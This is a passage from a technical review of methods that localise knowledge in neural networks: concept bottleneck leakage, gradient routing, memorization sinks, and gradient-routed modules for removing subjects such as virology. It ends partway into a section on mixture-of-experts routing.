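*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) used a stricter test, shuffling the concept labels among the images before training, so that a photograph of a crow might get the labels of a teapot. The labels keep their overall statistics but no longer describe the images. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 1 per cent on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories.

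| Model | Accuracy after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|
| Binary bottleneck | 1.0 |
| Park's latent class model, also binary | 1.0 |
| Stochastic | 5.0 |
| Label-free | 65.3 |

The label-free model replaces human concept labels with scores from a vision-language model, which rates how well an image matches a phrase. It reached 64.8 per cent with the correct scores, so the meaning of its 892 concepts contributed nothing measurable to its accuracy. Presumably 892 arbitrary mixtures of a trained network's features are enough to recognise the category, much as Béna and Goodman could read digits from untrained units. Giving the model the true concepts sharply lowered its accuracy, but raised the binary model's from 62.0 to 75.1 per cent.

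In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found that labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from expert labels, and that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its concepts.

Switching from continuous to binary concept scores lowers accuracy only slightly when the concepts nearly determine the answer. In Park's main experiments, accuracy fell by 0.3 points on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. When the concepts provide little information about the answer, as in the two shape tasks, most of the accuracy is lost. Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty about the concepts. If a half-hidden wing scores 0.6, f can avoid relying on it, but rounding the score to 1 removes the sign that the wing was uncertain.

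### Side channels

If the concepts are not enough to predict the output, the designer can add units with no assigned meaning and let f read them too. These units can carry the extra information, so it need not distort the named units. But f may come to rely on the unnamed units and ignore the concepts. In that case, correcting a concept changes the output little, and the model is effectively an ordinary network that also outputs a list of attributes.

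Concept embedding models do not fully separate the two kinds of unit, because each concept's vector can also carry other information about the image. Parisini and colleagues point out that such models keep almost the same accuracy on CUB after the designer deletes up to 90 per cent of the concepts, so most of that accuracy cannot depend on having the full list. A correction swaps one vector for another, and both can contain leaked information. A leaky model of this kind may therefore respond well to corrections, so a good response does not prove that the concepts are free of leakage.

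### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, June 2026) objects to removing all leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to the list will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it detects the listed concepts. Designers must then choose between an inaccurate model and one that gets some information from outside the concepts.

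*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers on concept bottlenecks, 72 of which used the CUB dataset. It notes that the common datasets were not designed for concept bottlenecks, and that it is unclear whether their lists of concepts are complete.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's representation Ĉᵢ splits into a part C̄ᵢ, which interventions change, and a remainder Rᵢ, and two conditions hold:

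- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders together hold everything in the input that helps with the answer and that the concepts leave out.
- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). Given everything else in the representation, the concept part tells as much about the answer as the true concept does given the other concepts.

To encourage both, the designer adds a training term, the task loss computed with all concepts set to their true values. This trains the final layer to predict well after a user corrects the concepts, which it can do most easily by using the corrected units.

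The main test used only 22 of CUB's concepts. A model with 500 extra unnamed units and this added loss identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model without extra units. Both models detected the concepts about equally well, and corrections helped the model with extra units more. Of the five units with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, about as many as two independently trained models with different random starts. Without the added loss, they shared 2.0. With the loss, then, the extra units did not displace the concepts, which answers the usual objection to side channels.

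The size of the gap depends on which concepts the designer keeps. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) selected 16 of CUB's 112 concepts that were informative and did not overlap much. With sequential training, its model reached 72.1 per cent accuracy with these 16, against 73.8 with all 112. The paper calls this a zero-leakage protocol, but that claim is too strong if the final layer receives continuous scores, which can still leak information. Even so, choosing better concepts may recover much of the accuracy that Espinosa Zarlenga attributes to leakage.

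Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete list of concepts prevents even a leak-free model from fully explaining its predictions. This seems wrong, because if a model computes its answer from binary concepts alone, nothing else needs explaining, even when the answer is mistaken. In a leaky model, the concepts explain only part of the answer, and the missing part may matter. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. If the grade score contains hidden information about whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes that information too.

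The defence works for a designer who wants accurate predictions that users can correct, provided the leaked information sits in separate units, but it does less for one who wants clean units. None of the reported measures shows whether the 500 extra units also encode the 22 concepts. The added loss gives f the true concepts, so the extra units don't need to duplicate them, but nothing penalises them for doing so. Switching off the "black wings" unit might therefore leave information about wing colour elsewhere in the model, and the same question arises for whole regions assigned by training data. The designer can check by training a probe to find wing colour in the unnamed units, then switching off the named unit and retraining f to see whether any lost ability returns.

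## Assigning training data to chosen parameters by masking gradients

Gradient routing restricts which parameters each training example can change, without changing the prediction loss, whereas a concept bottleneck assigns meanings to units through the loss. To keep all of a network's French in one block of neurons, an engineer would let French text update only that block. Deleting the block after training should then remove the French. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and tested it on small image networks and on language models of up to 0.7 billion parameters.

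### Masking the backward pass

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network computes its output and loss, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to find the slope for each parameter. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. If a is any quantity that the network computes, the masked slope of the loss L with respect to a is

g(a) = Σ_b α(a, b) × g(b) × ∂b/∂a

The sum runs over every quantity b that the network computes directly from a, starting from g(L) = 1. The numbers α form the mask, and setting them all to 1 gives ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient, and a negative α reverses it, which pushes the parameters that receive it towards a worse answer. Each training example can have its own mask, but Cloud and colleagues usually choose one mask for each class of data and apply it to a few layers.

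A simple network has an input x, two hidden units h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = w₂x, and an output y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂. If x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3, the activations are 2 and 1, and y = 5. If the correct answer is 3 and the loss is half the squared error, the slope at y is 2. If the engineer has assigned this example to the first unit, α is 1 between h₁ and y and 0 between h₂ and y. The masked slopes are 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 at h₁ and 0 × 2 × 3 = 0 at h₂. The middle column of numbers below follows from these slopes.

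| Slope of the loss for | No mask | Mask on activations | Mask on parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (into unit 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w₂ (into unit 2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| v₁ (out of unit 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| v₂ (out of unit 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x | 10 | 4 | 10 |

Both units contributed to the answer, but the mask leaves w₂ unchanged, even though ordinary training would have changed it most. The mask has two side effects. The second unit's outgoing weight v₂ still learns from the example, because its slope doesn't pass through the mask. And if x came from an earlier layer, that layer would receive a slope of 4 instead of 10, so it would learn as if the second unit didn't exist. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by computing every slope normally and then discarding those of the protected parameters, as in the last column. In a model trained on English and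 Spanish stories, this version removed more Spanish and did less harm to English.

### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing on an autoencoder for handwritten digits. An encoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. The mask let digits 0–4 train the encoder only through the first 16 numbers, and digits 5–9 only through the last 16.

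To find out what each half of the code lacked, the researchers trained two more decoders, called certificates, without altering the code. Each certificate received only one half and was trained to redraw all ten digits. If the main decoder can redraw a 3 but the certificate for the second half can't, the information needed to draw the 3 is probably in the first half. A certificate's failure is fairly convincing evidence that its half lacks the information, because the certificate has three layers and Béna and Goodman had found that a strong readout can succeed even on untrained units.

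The table shows the certificate's average error per pixel when its only input is the second half of the 32 numbers. That half should encode only digits 5–9. One of the penalties is an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of all 32 numbers, and the other penalizes correlations between the two halves. The third row is for training with only the L1 penalty.

| How the autoencoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
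|---|---|---|
| All digits, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Only 5–9, no routing or penalties | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Only 5–9, L1 penalty | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| All digits, penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All digits, routing only | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All digits, routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |

The second row shows that a code trained only on 5–9 still contains enough information to redraw 0–4, presumably because the digits share strokes. So keeping the updates from 0–4 away from the second half is not enough to keep information about those digits out of it.

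The L1 penalty increases the loss for every number the network uses, so the code tends to drop information that isn't needed to reconstruct its own digits. In the third row, the penalty removed most of the information about 0–4 without any routing. But when both halves had to encode all the digits, the penalties could not separate the two sets of digits. Routing assigned each half its own digits, and the penalties removed information about the others. In the last row, the certificate produced almost the same output for every digit from 0 to 4. Routing alone did not produce a split. With routing alone, the certificate failed on both sets of digits, or succeeded on both in a variant with a separate main decoder for each set.

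Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" for the task, and other settings gave less striking results. Most other ways of dividing the digits also worked, including ten parts with one digit each. On CIFAR-100, the same approach divided a classifier's internal encoding by category but made the classifier much less accurate. Quick checks suggested that routing, not the penalty, caused the drop in accuracy.

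### One dimension for California

In a language model with 303 million parameters, the researchers assigned the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. When "California" was the next token, the mask let the gradient pass through only that dimension in layers 6 to 18. The model trained normally on all other tokens.

They then ranked the model's tokens by how closely their output weights aligned with the dimension. Three forms of "California" came first, followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida. The top 300 also include "Yosemite", "Schwarzenegger" and "almonds", along with "timeout" and "villain". When they shifted the value of this one dimension while the model wrote text, four of five samples mentioned California, compared with none of five without the shift. The quality of the shifted samples was poor, and one placed the Californian wine industry in Florida.

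Steering with the dimension can push the model towards writing about California. But the researchers did not delete the dimension, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs it to write about the topic.

### Expand, route and ablate

Cloud and colleagues use a three-step procedure to remove an ability from a model. They tested it with a 28-million-parameter model and a dataset of 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set, which the final model should handle badly, contained every story that mentions trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the dataset. The other stories formed the retain set.

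The first step, expand, adds 64 new neurons to the MLP block in each of the first five layers. The second, route, trains the whole model from scratch. The new neurons learn normally from every story, but on tokens typical of the forget set, a mask weakens or reverses the gradient to the original neurons in those layers. "Tree", which occurs only in forget stories, has a mask value of −0.75 for the original neurons. "Bird", which is about four times as common in forget stories as in the others, has a value of about 0.27, and "the" has a value of 1. The third step, ablate, deletes the new neurons and briefly trains the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage.

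The final model had a loss of 1.91 on forget stories, compared with 1.47 for an ordinary model. Its loss on retain stories was also slightly higher, at 1.67 compared with 1.59, but this increase became negligible when forget stories made up 5 per cent of the data. A control model was expanded in the same way but trained without the masks. Deleting its added neurons had almost no effect, so the masks had made the added neurons important in the model trained with them.

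The negative mask values might have taught the original neurons to suppress words like "tree" while keeping the underlying knowledge, so that deleting the new neurons only exposed the suppression. The loss would then be especially high on the words that the masks targeted. In preliminary measurements, however, the routed model did better on those words than a model that had never seen the forget stories, and worse on the other words in those stories.

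### Filtering, unlearning and domain experts

The simplest alternative is data filtering, leaving out the forget stories and training from scratch. Another is to train on everything and unlearn the forget stories afterwards. This comparison uses representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the trained model so that forget text produces meaningless activations. A third option, DEMix, replaces each MLP block with two experts, one for each set of stories, and deletes the forget experts after training.

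A model that has only learned to hide an ability can recover it quickly, so Cloud and colleagues retrained the models on up to 64 forget stories. The routed model was almost as hard to retrain as the filtered one, while the RMU model recovered after less than one batch of data. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text it took to return to the ordinary model's loss on biology. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, while the routed model and a model trained on strictly filtered data each needed 92 million.

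Filtering therefore removes the ability at least as well as routing if every forget story has a label. Routing's practical advantage is that one training run produces models both with and without the ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) has since used a related method to approximate several filtered models at once, at sizes of up to 5 billion parameters.

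Routing does better than filtering when labels are missing. Cloud and colleagues labelled only some of the forget stories and treated the others as retain stories. With 60 per cent labelled, the loss on forget stories after retraining (higher is better) was 1.53 for routing and 1.49 for filtering. Routing's lead was small, but it held at every proportion they tried below 100 per cent. DEMix was not as resistant to missing labels.

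### Absorption

An unlabelled forget story can update every parameter in a routed model, just as in an ordinary one. Cloud and colleagues propose that the routed model still has this advantage because the assigned region absorbs what the model learns from these stories. Labelled stories first build useful features in the region. Those features also help to predict unlabelled stories on the same topic, so less error remains to drive the rest of the network to learn the same features.

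For example, in the network with two hidden units, let the input again be 1 and the correct output for the topic also be 1. Suppose labelled examples have trained only the first unit, so that w₁ = v₁ = 0.9 while w₂ = v₂ = 0.1. The output is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which leaves an error of 0.18. An unlabelled example then sends a signal of 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162 to w₁ and 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.018 to w₂. If training continues in small steps until the error is gone, the second unit's contribution grows from 0.01 to 0.012. If both units had started with weights of 0.1 and learned from every example, each would have ended up contributing 0.5.

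The second unit learns little because the first already supplies most of the answer. The first also receives nine-tenths of the remaining signal, so the assignment reinforces itself.

All this requires the first unit to be on for unlabelled examples. If it were off, the output would be 0.01, the error would be 0.99, and the second unit would learn the whole topic. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda that follows up the original paper, gives this as the reason some other modular methods fail when labels are missing. In DEMix, the forget expert doesn't process unlabelled stories, so it can't stop the retain expert from learning the same thing.

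### How good the evidence for absorption is

The California experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The researchers assigned only "California" to a dimension, and Oregon and Texas aligned with it too. But language models tend to give related words similar output weights anyway, so moving "California" to a dimension would probably move other states toward it as well.

A test on virology has a similar weakness. Cloud and colleagues assigned 20 words, such as "virus" and "herpes", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of their largest model. They deleted those neurons, repaired the model with ordinary web text, and retrained it on two virology examples. Even with the 20 words left out of the loss calculation, the loss ended 0.171 above its original level on virology text, compared with 0.032 on web text. Before the repair, however, the deletion had raised the loss by 1.94 on web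 text and 1.69 on virology text. Some of the final difference may therefore be due to repairing the model with web text.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model in which Spanish had its own small region, then measured the learning signal, meaning how strongly new text would change each part of the model without masks. Relative to the size of the parameters, Spanish text would have changed the region much more than the rest of the model, and English text would have changed the region much less. This fits the idea of absorption, in which a region attracts the signal from its own topic. But the rest of the model received almost as strong a signal from Spanish as from English. They suggest that the direction of an update may matter as well as its size. Their tests with missing labels support absorption more directly.

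The evidence for absorption is weaker in reinforcement learning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), who include two of the original researchers, call their evidence "weak". In their exploratory experiments, gradient sizes did not clearly distinguish the assigned region from the rest of the network. They use "absorption" more narrowly, to mean that the region takes a larger share of each update. If the region already makes a behaviour likely, every update becomes smaller, which they treat as a separate mechanism. Both happen at once in the two-unit example, where the smaller error alone cuts the signal to w₂ from 0.098 to 0.018. An assigned region could therefore protect the rest of a network even if it did not take a larger share of each update.

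### Whether assigning is easier than finding

Cloud and colleagues argue that assigning a concept to a location before training avoids a difficult search for it afterwards. They note that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune the neurons that seemed to hold it, perhaps because the search missed some of the relevant parts. Li and Subramani's results support this argument, since two search methods selected largely different parts of the model for the same task.

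The comparison with RMU doesn't test the argument, though, because RMU scrambles activations without searching for where the knowledge is. A direct test would be to search an ordinary model for the 320 neurons that matter most for stories about trees, then compare the effects of deleting them with the effects of deleting the 320 neurons that the expand step adds.

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) came closer to such a test. It trained models on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times, then used two search methods to find and delete the neurons that had memorised the repeated stories. Both methods did more general damage when removing these stories than when removing memorised strings of random tokens. Finding the right neurons therefore does seem hard when the unwanted content resembles everything else the model has learned.

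Assigning neurons with gradient masks did not work well either. Ghosal and colleagues updated one group of MLP neurons only on the repeated stories and the rest only on the other stories. This is stricter than expand, route and ablate, where ordinary stories update every neuron. Even before any deletion, the masked model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, partly because its general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories. Deleting the neurons assigned to the repeated stories made its predictions worse still, and this effect grew as training went on. The two groups were both active in every forward pass during training, so the general neurons had come to depend on the others.

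The researchers got better results by giving each story its own selection from a pool of neurons and switching off the rest of the pool. The neurons outside the pool learned from every story. After the researchers deleted the pool, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model and had lost much of what it had memorised. This method still assigns data in advance, but it controls the forward pass as well as the updates. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) makes the assignment after training. It adds new parameters to the trained model, redirects the effects of corrupted data into them, and then drops them.

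The assigned region must be on for unlabelled examples to absorb anything from them, but if it is always on, the rest of the network learns to rely on it, which makes the region harder to remove. Shilov and colleagues therefore switch it off only for a sample of text that they are confident is unrelated to the region's topic, which in their language experiment was a quarter of the English stories. The other parameters learn to work without the region, while unlabelled Spanish text still passes through it.

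## How clean the assigned regions stay

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, switches the assigned region off for only a small part of the training text and never lets the rest of the network learn from text labelled for that region. Two other methods, memorization sinks and gradient-routed auxiliary modules, keep their regions off much more of the time and let the rest of the network learn from such text. These choices affect how much of its subject a region holds, how much ends up elsewhere, and what breaks when an engineer deletes the region.

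### Why separately trained neurons depend on each other

In the masking experiment by Ghosal and colleagues, memory neurons were assigned to the repeated stories, and the general neurons never learned from those stories. Deleting the memory neurons nevertheless did growing damage to the model. Masking stops a neuron from learning, but the neuron still contributes to the output. The general neurons therefore learned to correct the errors of the whole network, including whatever the memory neurons added.

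Suppose the correct output on ordinary stories is 2, and the general neurons supply all of it. The memory neurons then learn a repeated story. Ordinary stories resemble it, so the memory neurons add 0.5 on those too, and the output rises to 2.5. Only the general neurons can learn from ordinary stories, so their output falls towards 1.5. If each step corrects a tenth of the error, deleting the memory neurons leaves the output on ordinary stories too low by 0.05 after one step, 0.33 after ten and nearly 0.5 after fifty.

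Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network in which only the second layer learns. They compare the network after the deletion with one that never saw the repeated example, and show that the two outputs for an input x differ by at least

Nγ(1 − γ)ᴺ c² ‖x‖

Here N is the number of steps since the memory neurons last changed, γ is the step size, and c, which must be positive, is the smallest similarity between any two inputs. The bound rises for about 1/γ steps and then falls, so it guarantees growing damage only early on. The evidence that the damage keeps growing after that comes from the experiment.

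### Giving each text its own neurons

Ghosal and colleagues' alternative, memorization sinks, gives each story its own selection of neurons from a pool, alongside shared neurons that are always on. In their small models, the pool made up 30 per cent of each MLP layer. A story's identification number determined which 30 per cent of the pool was active, so the same neurons switched on whenever the story recurred. Because the selection changes between stories, the pool makes no fixed contribution that the shared neurons could learn to correct for.

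The shared neurons also memorise the repeated stories at first, but training on other stories gradually erases what they memorised. Suppose each reading of a story adds 1 unit of memory to a group of neurons, and each step on another story erases 0.008 units if the group is on. Over 10,000 steps, 100 of them on this story, the shared neurons, which are always on, keep 100 − 9,900 × 0.008 ≈ 21 units. Pool neurons are on for only 30 per cent of the other stories, so they keep 100 − 2,970 × 0.008 ≈ 76. Once the pool predicts the story well, the shared neurons also have little error left to learn from. The shared neurons retain grammar because other stories reinforce it.

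The separation is only partial. After the researchers deleted the pool, the loss on the repeated stories was about two-thirds that of a model that never memorised them. The method failed when each story switched on 70 per cent of the pool, as the erasure argument predicts. The method also depends on identifying repeats. Giving a story the wrong number 10 per cent of the time did little harm, but at 50 per cent the pool isolated the memorised text much less well. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters trained mostly on web text, deleting the pool closed at least half the gap in loss between repeated and new stories.

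In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan assigned each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles a selection of neurons. Each layer of their billion-parameter model had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, of which each article used 100. To remove an article, they replaced its selection with that of the most similar other article. The model then lost most of the facts found only in the removed article and kept those that other articles also contain. On both kinds of fact, it closely matched a model trained without the article. On four general benchmarks, their model averaged 56.0 per cent, against 55.5 for an ordinary model.

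This is much cleaner than the earlier result, and the far smaller overlap between selections is a likely reason. When the researchers increased the overlap, slightly more article-specific knowledge leaked into the shared neurons.

### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking on a whole subject, biology, in a model with 254 million parameters. The region assigned to biology had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. Articles that Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, 3.7 per cent of the text, ran through the whole network but updated only that region. The researchers turned the region off for a random tenth of the other articles. The remaining nine-tenths trained the whole network, because an article on another subject can still contain some biology.

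They compared this with two filters. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make losses comparable, they worked out how much training compute an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The table gives this as a percentage of a full training run's compute.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking, region deleted |
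|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 93 | 33 | 62 |
| General | 110 | 115 | 95 |

The filtered models exceed 100 on general articles because they spent the same total compute on less biology. Selective masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Part of the difference in biology could reflect a weaker model, so the researchers also compared the runs at equal loss on the other articles, and selective masking still had the higher loss on biology. But all three methods leave very little biology, and the researchers acknowledge that filtering might be good enough in a setting like this. They expect it to do worse on frontier models, which could learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses.

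Masking the parameters in every layer matters here. The original form of gradient routing, which masks activations in some layers, ended training with losses that the weakly filtered model reached about 20 per cent of the way through its own training.

### Measuring leakage from unlabelled text

To measure leakage directly, Shilov and colleagues returned to the model trained on English and Spanish stories and withheld the labels from some of the Spanish. They then determined how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on, along with all the English, to reach the same loss on Spanish. Leakage is this amount divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish.

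With 20 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the region assigned to Spanish, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

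Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the region stayed the same size and its share of the MLP neurons dropped from 12.5 to about 3 per cent. The training text also grew, so model size may not be the only cause.

The leakage figures may be too low. Deleting a region can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if other knowledge survives. The researchers corrected for this with a small adjustment to the output in their other tests, but not in the leakage measurements. They also chose which stories to leave unlabelled themselves, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question for their own method.

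The learning signals described earlier were strongest in the Spanish region relative to its size, but they came from a model trained with every Spanish story labelled. They show where the model learns new Spanish once the region has formed, but not whether a region forms properly when labels are missing. The low leakage is better evidence that it does.

### Modules for four dual-use subjects

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) so that a developer could give a vetted laboratory a model that knows virology and give everyone else the same model without it. Each MLP block has a large core and one small module per subject:

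output = core(x) + Σᵢ mᵢ moduleᵢ(x)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads a virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the core and the other shared parameters learn from it only with probability p. On general text, the core always runs and learns, and with probability q a randomly chosen module runs and learns too. In the main experiment p was 0.5 and q was 0.2, so each of the four modules was on for about 5 per cent of the general text.

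In that experiment, a model with 800 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general papers had the same format as the specialised ones, so a module could not score well just by learning what a paper looks like. With a subject's module off, the model did about as well on that subject as a model that had never trained on it. With the module on, it nearly matched an ordinary model, reaching 98 per cent on virology by a compute measure similar to the one above.

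The exact figures are clearer in a smaller experiment on children's stories, where 4 of the 48 topics had modules.

| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Removed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94 | 95 | 77 |
| Separate filtered models | 96 | 96 | 78 |
| Adapters | 84 | 93 | 69 |
| DEMix | 25 | 18 | 26 |

The score of 77 on removed topics is close to the filtered models' 78, so it doesn't show that the removal failed. Stories about aliens consist mostly of the same simple language as other stories, so a model can predict much of them without having been trained on any. DEMix did badly because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn that language from a small share of the data.

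The researchers first trained a main model without the four topics, then froze it and trained small additions called adapters on those topics. The adapters did as well as GRAM on the dual-use subjects, so a developer with accurate labels can get similar separation by filtering the subjects out first and adding them later. GRAM did better in two other tests. Its performance on virology stayed the same with all four modules on, whereas adapters interfered with each other. When half the data had no labels, GRAM scored 60 on the removed subjects, where lower is better, compared with 85 for both adapters and filtering. In that test, every module ran and learned on the unlabelled text, and the researchers had to shrink each module from 10 to 1.25 per cent of the size of an ordinary MLP block to get good results.

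From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's scores stayed close to those of filtering on both general text and removed subjects. Both methods' scores on removed subjects fell as models grew, because an ordinary model's advantage on a subject depends increasingly on having been trained on it. These scores are relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The comparison with filtering covers only models that keep virology, with a single run at each of the two largest sizes. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, has not used GRAM in its production models and is unsure whether it ever will.

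At 5 billion parameters, the score on the retained subject was higher than with filtering. Roland and colleagues attribute this to letting each update combine several kinds of text, whereas each update in the smaller runs used only one. In a test at 200 million parameters, this change raised the score on retained subjects from 75 to 111 but left the score on removed subjects almost unchanged, at 69 compared with 70. How much a module learns is therefore partly separate from how much leaks out of it.

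### What the regions hold and what breaks without them

The next table sets out the choices that seem to matter most, including those in the masking experiment that failed.

| Method | Does the rest of the network learn from the region's text? | How often is the region on for other text? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking the repeated stories | General neurons never do | Always, but without learning |
| Selective gradient masking | Never | 75 to 90% of it |
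| Memorization sinks | Always | Each pool neuron for about 1 to 30% of it |
| GRAM | 30 to 50% of the time | Each module for about 5 to 12% of it |

The biology region in the Wikipedia model held little biology. Even before the deletion, the model's loss on biology was what an ordinary model would reach with 15 per cent of the compute. Shilov and colleagues had therefore mostly kept the model from learning biology, and deleting the region removed the little it had learned. A looser version had a region of 256 neurons and let biology articles update some of the shared parameters. It scored 70 before the deletion and 12 after, so its region came closer to holding the subject. GRAM's modules do better still, probably because they are larger, the core learns some of the subject too, and training drew on specialised text three or four times as often as its share of the data would imply.

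A sink's capacity matters in the same way. In a test on a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to the average probability of plausible wrong ones. The ratio was about 1 with 50 pool neurons per article and about 5.8 with 250. The number of pool neurons had no consistent effect on the knowledge that remained in the model after it lost an article's selected neurons.

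The biology region was active and trained on nine-tenths of the non-biology text, so it could easily have learned other subjects. It probably did, because after the region was deleted the model scored only 62 on medicine, chemistry and environment, compared with 93 for the weakly filtered model. GRAM's modules are trained on much less general text. Gradually turning one up from zero to full strength improved performance on its own subject and did not change performance on general text.

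In the Wikipedia model with sinks, each pool neuron serves about 75,000 articles, and only the combination of 100 neurons is specific to one article. The researchers removed an article by switching to another selection of neurons, which leaves the weights in place. Permanently deleting the article's neurons would also remove, on average, 1.25 of the 100 neurons that every other article uses. One such deletion might do little harm, but the losses would add up over many, and the researchers did not test permanent deletion.

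GRAM gives the most direct evidence on how much the core comes to depend on the modules, because Roland and colleagues varied q, the probability that a module is active on general stories during training. With q at 0, the model scored 98 on general stories with every module off but 87 with one on, because the core had never been trained with a module on such text. With q between 0.4 and 0.8, it scored about 93 either way. With q at 1, the core had never processed general stories alone, and deleting the modules lowered the score to 79. This matches the failed masking experiment, in which the memory neurons were always on. Training with the region off for a tenth to a fifth of the general text seems to be enough to avoid most of the damage from removing it.

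The masked model in that experiment also performed worse because its general neurons could not learn from the repeated stories, which made up 39 per cent of its training data (12,800 of 32,800 stories). Selective masking withheld only the 3.7 per cent of Wikipedia that was about biology.

Researchers still disagree over whether the rest of the network should learn from a region's text at all. Ghosal and colleagues argue that masking gradients prevents a model from learning across sources. Roland and colleagues reply that restricting the updates should isolate a subject better, and their tests on stories show the drawback of not restricting them. Raising p from 0 to 1 improved performance on general stories from 90 to 97 and on retained topics from 88 to 104, but it also raised performance on removed topics from 69 to 89.

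Sinks let the shared neurons learn from all the training data, but they still isolated a whole body of text in one test. The seven Harry Potter books were one source among about 5,000, and switching off the neurons selected for them left a model that predicted the books no better than one never trained on them. The books are full of invented names that few other texts reinforce, whereas a topic such as virology overlaps with medicine and other areas of biology. Sinks may therefore leave much more knowledge in the shared neurons when the target is a topic, but no one has compared the two methods on the same data.

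## What experts specialise in under ordinary training

Gradient routing determines what a region of a network specialises in by controlling which text trains it. A mixture-of-experts model is also divided into parts, called experts, before training starts, but its designers usually do not assign them subjects. They use experts to save computation, because a model that runs only a few of them on each token may use just 2 to 15 per cent of its parameters at a time. These models therefore show how ordinary training shapes modules that have no assigned roles.

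### Routing one token

Designers replace a transformer's MLP block with N parallel ones, the experts, and add a router, a matrix R with one row rᵢ per expert. The router takes the token's hidden state x, which is the list of activations entering the layer, and computes a score and a probability for each expert:

zᵢ = rᵢ · x, gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by probability:

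y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

In this example, a layer has four experts, k = 2 and a token with x = (2, 1). Each expert outputs a single number to keep the example short.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Probability | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.64 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.09 | not computed |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.03 | not computed |

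The layer outputs 0.64 × 3 − 0.24 × 1, or about 1.7. Some models first rescale the chosen probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here that gives 0.73 and 0.27, and an output of about 1.9. Experts 3 and 4 contribute nothing to the prediction, so they learn nothing from this token.

### Load balancing

Without any intervention, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts, much as it did in Mittal and colleagues' modular networks. The usual remedy, as Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) describe it in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, is an extra term in the loss:

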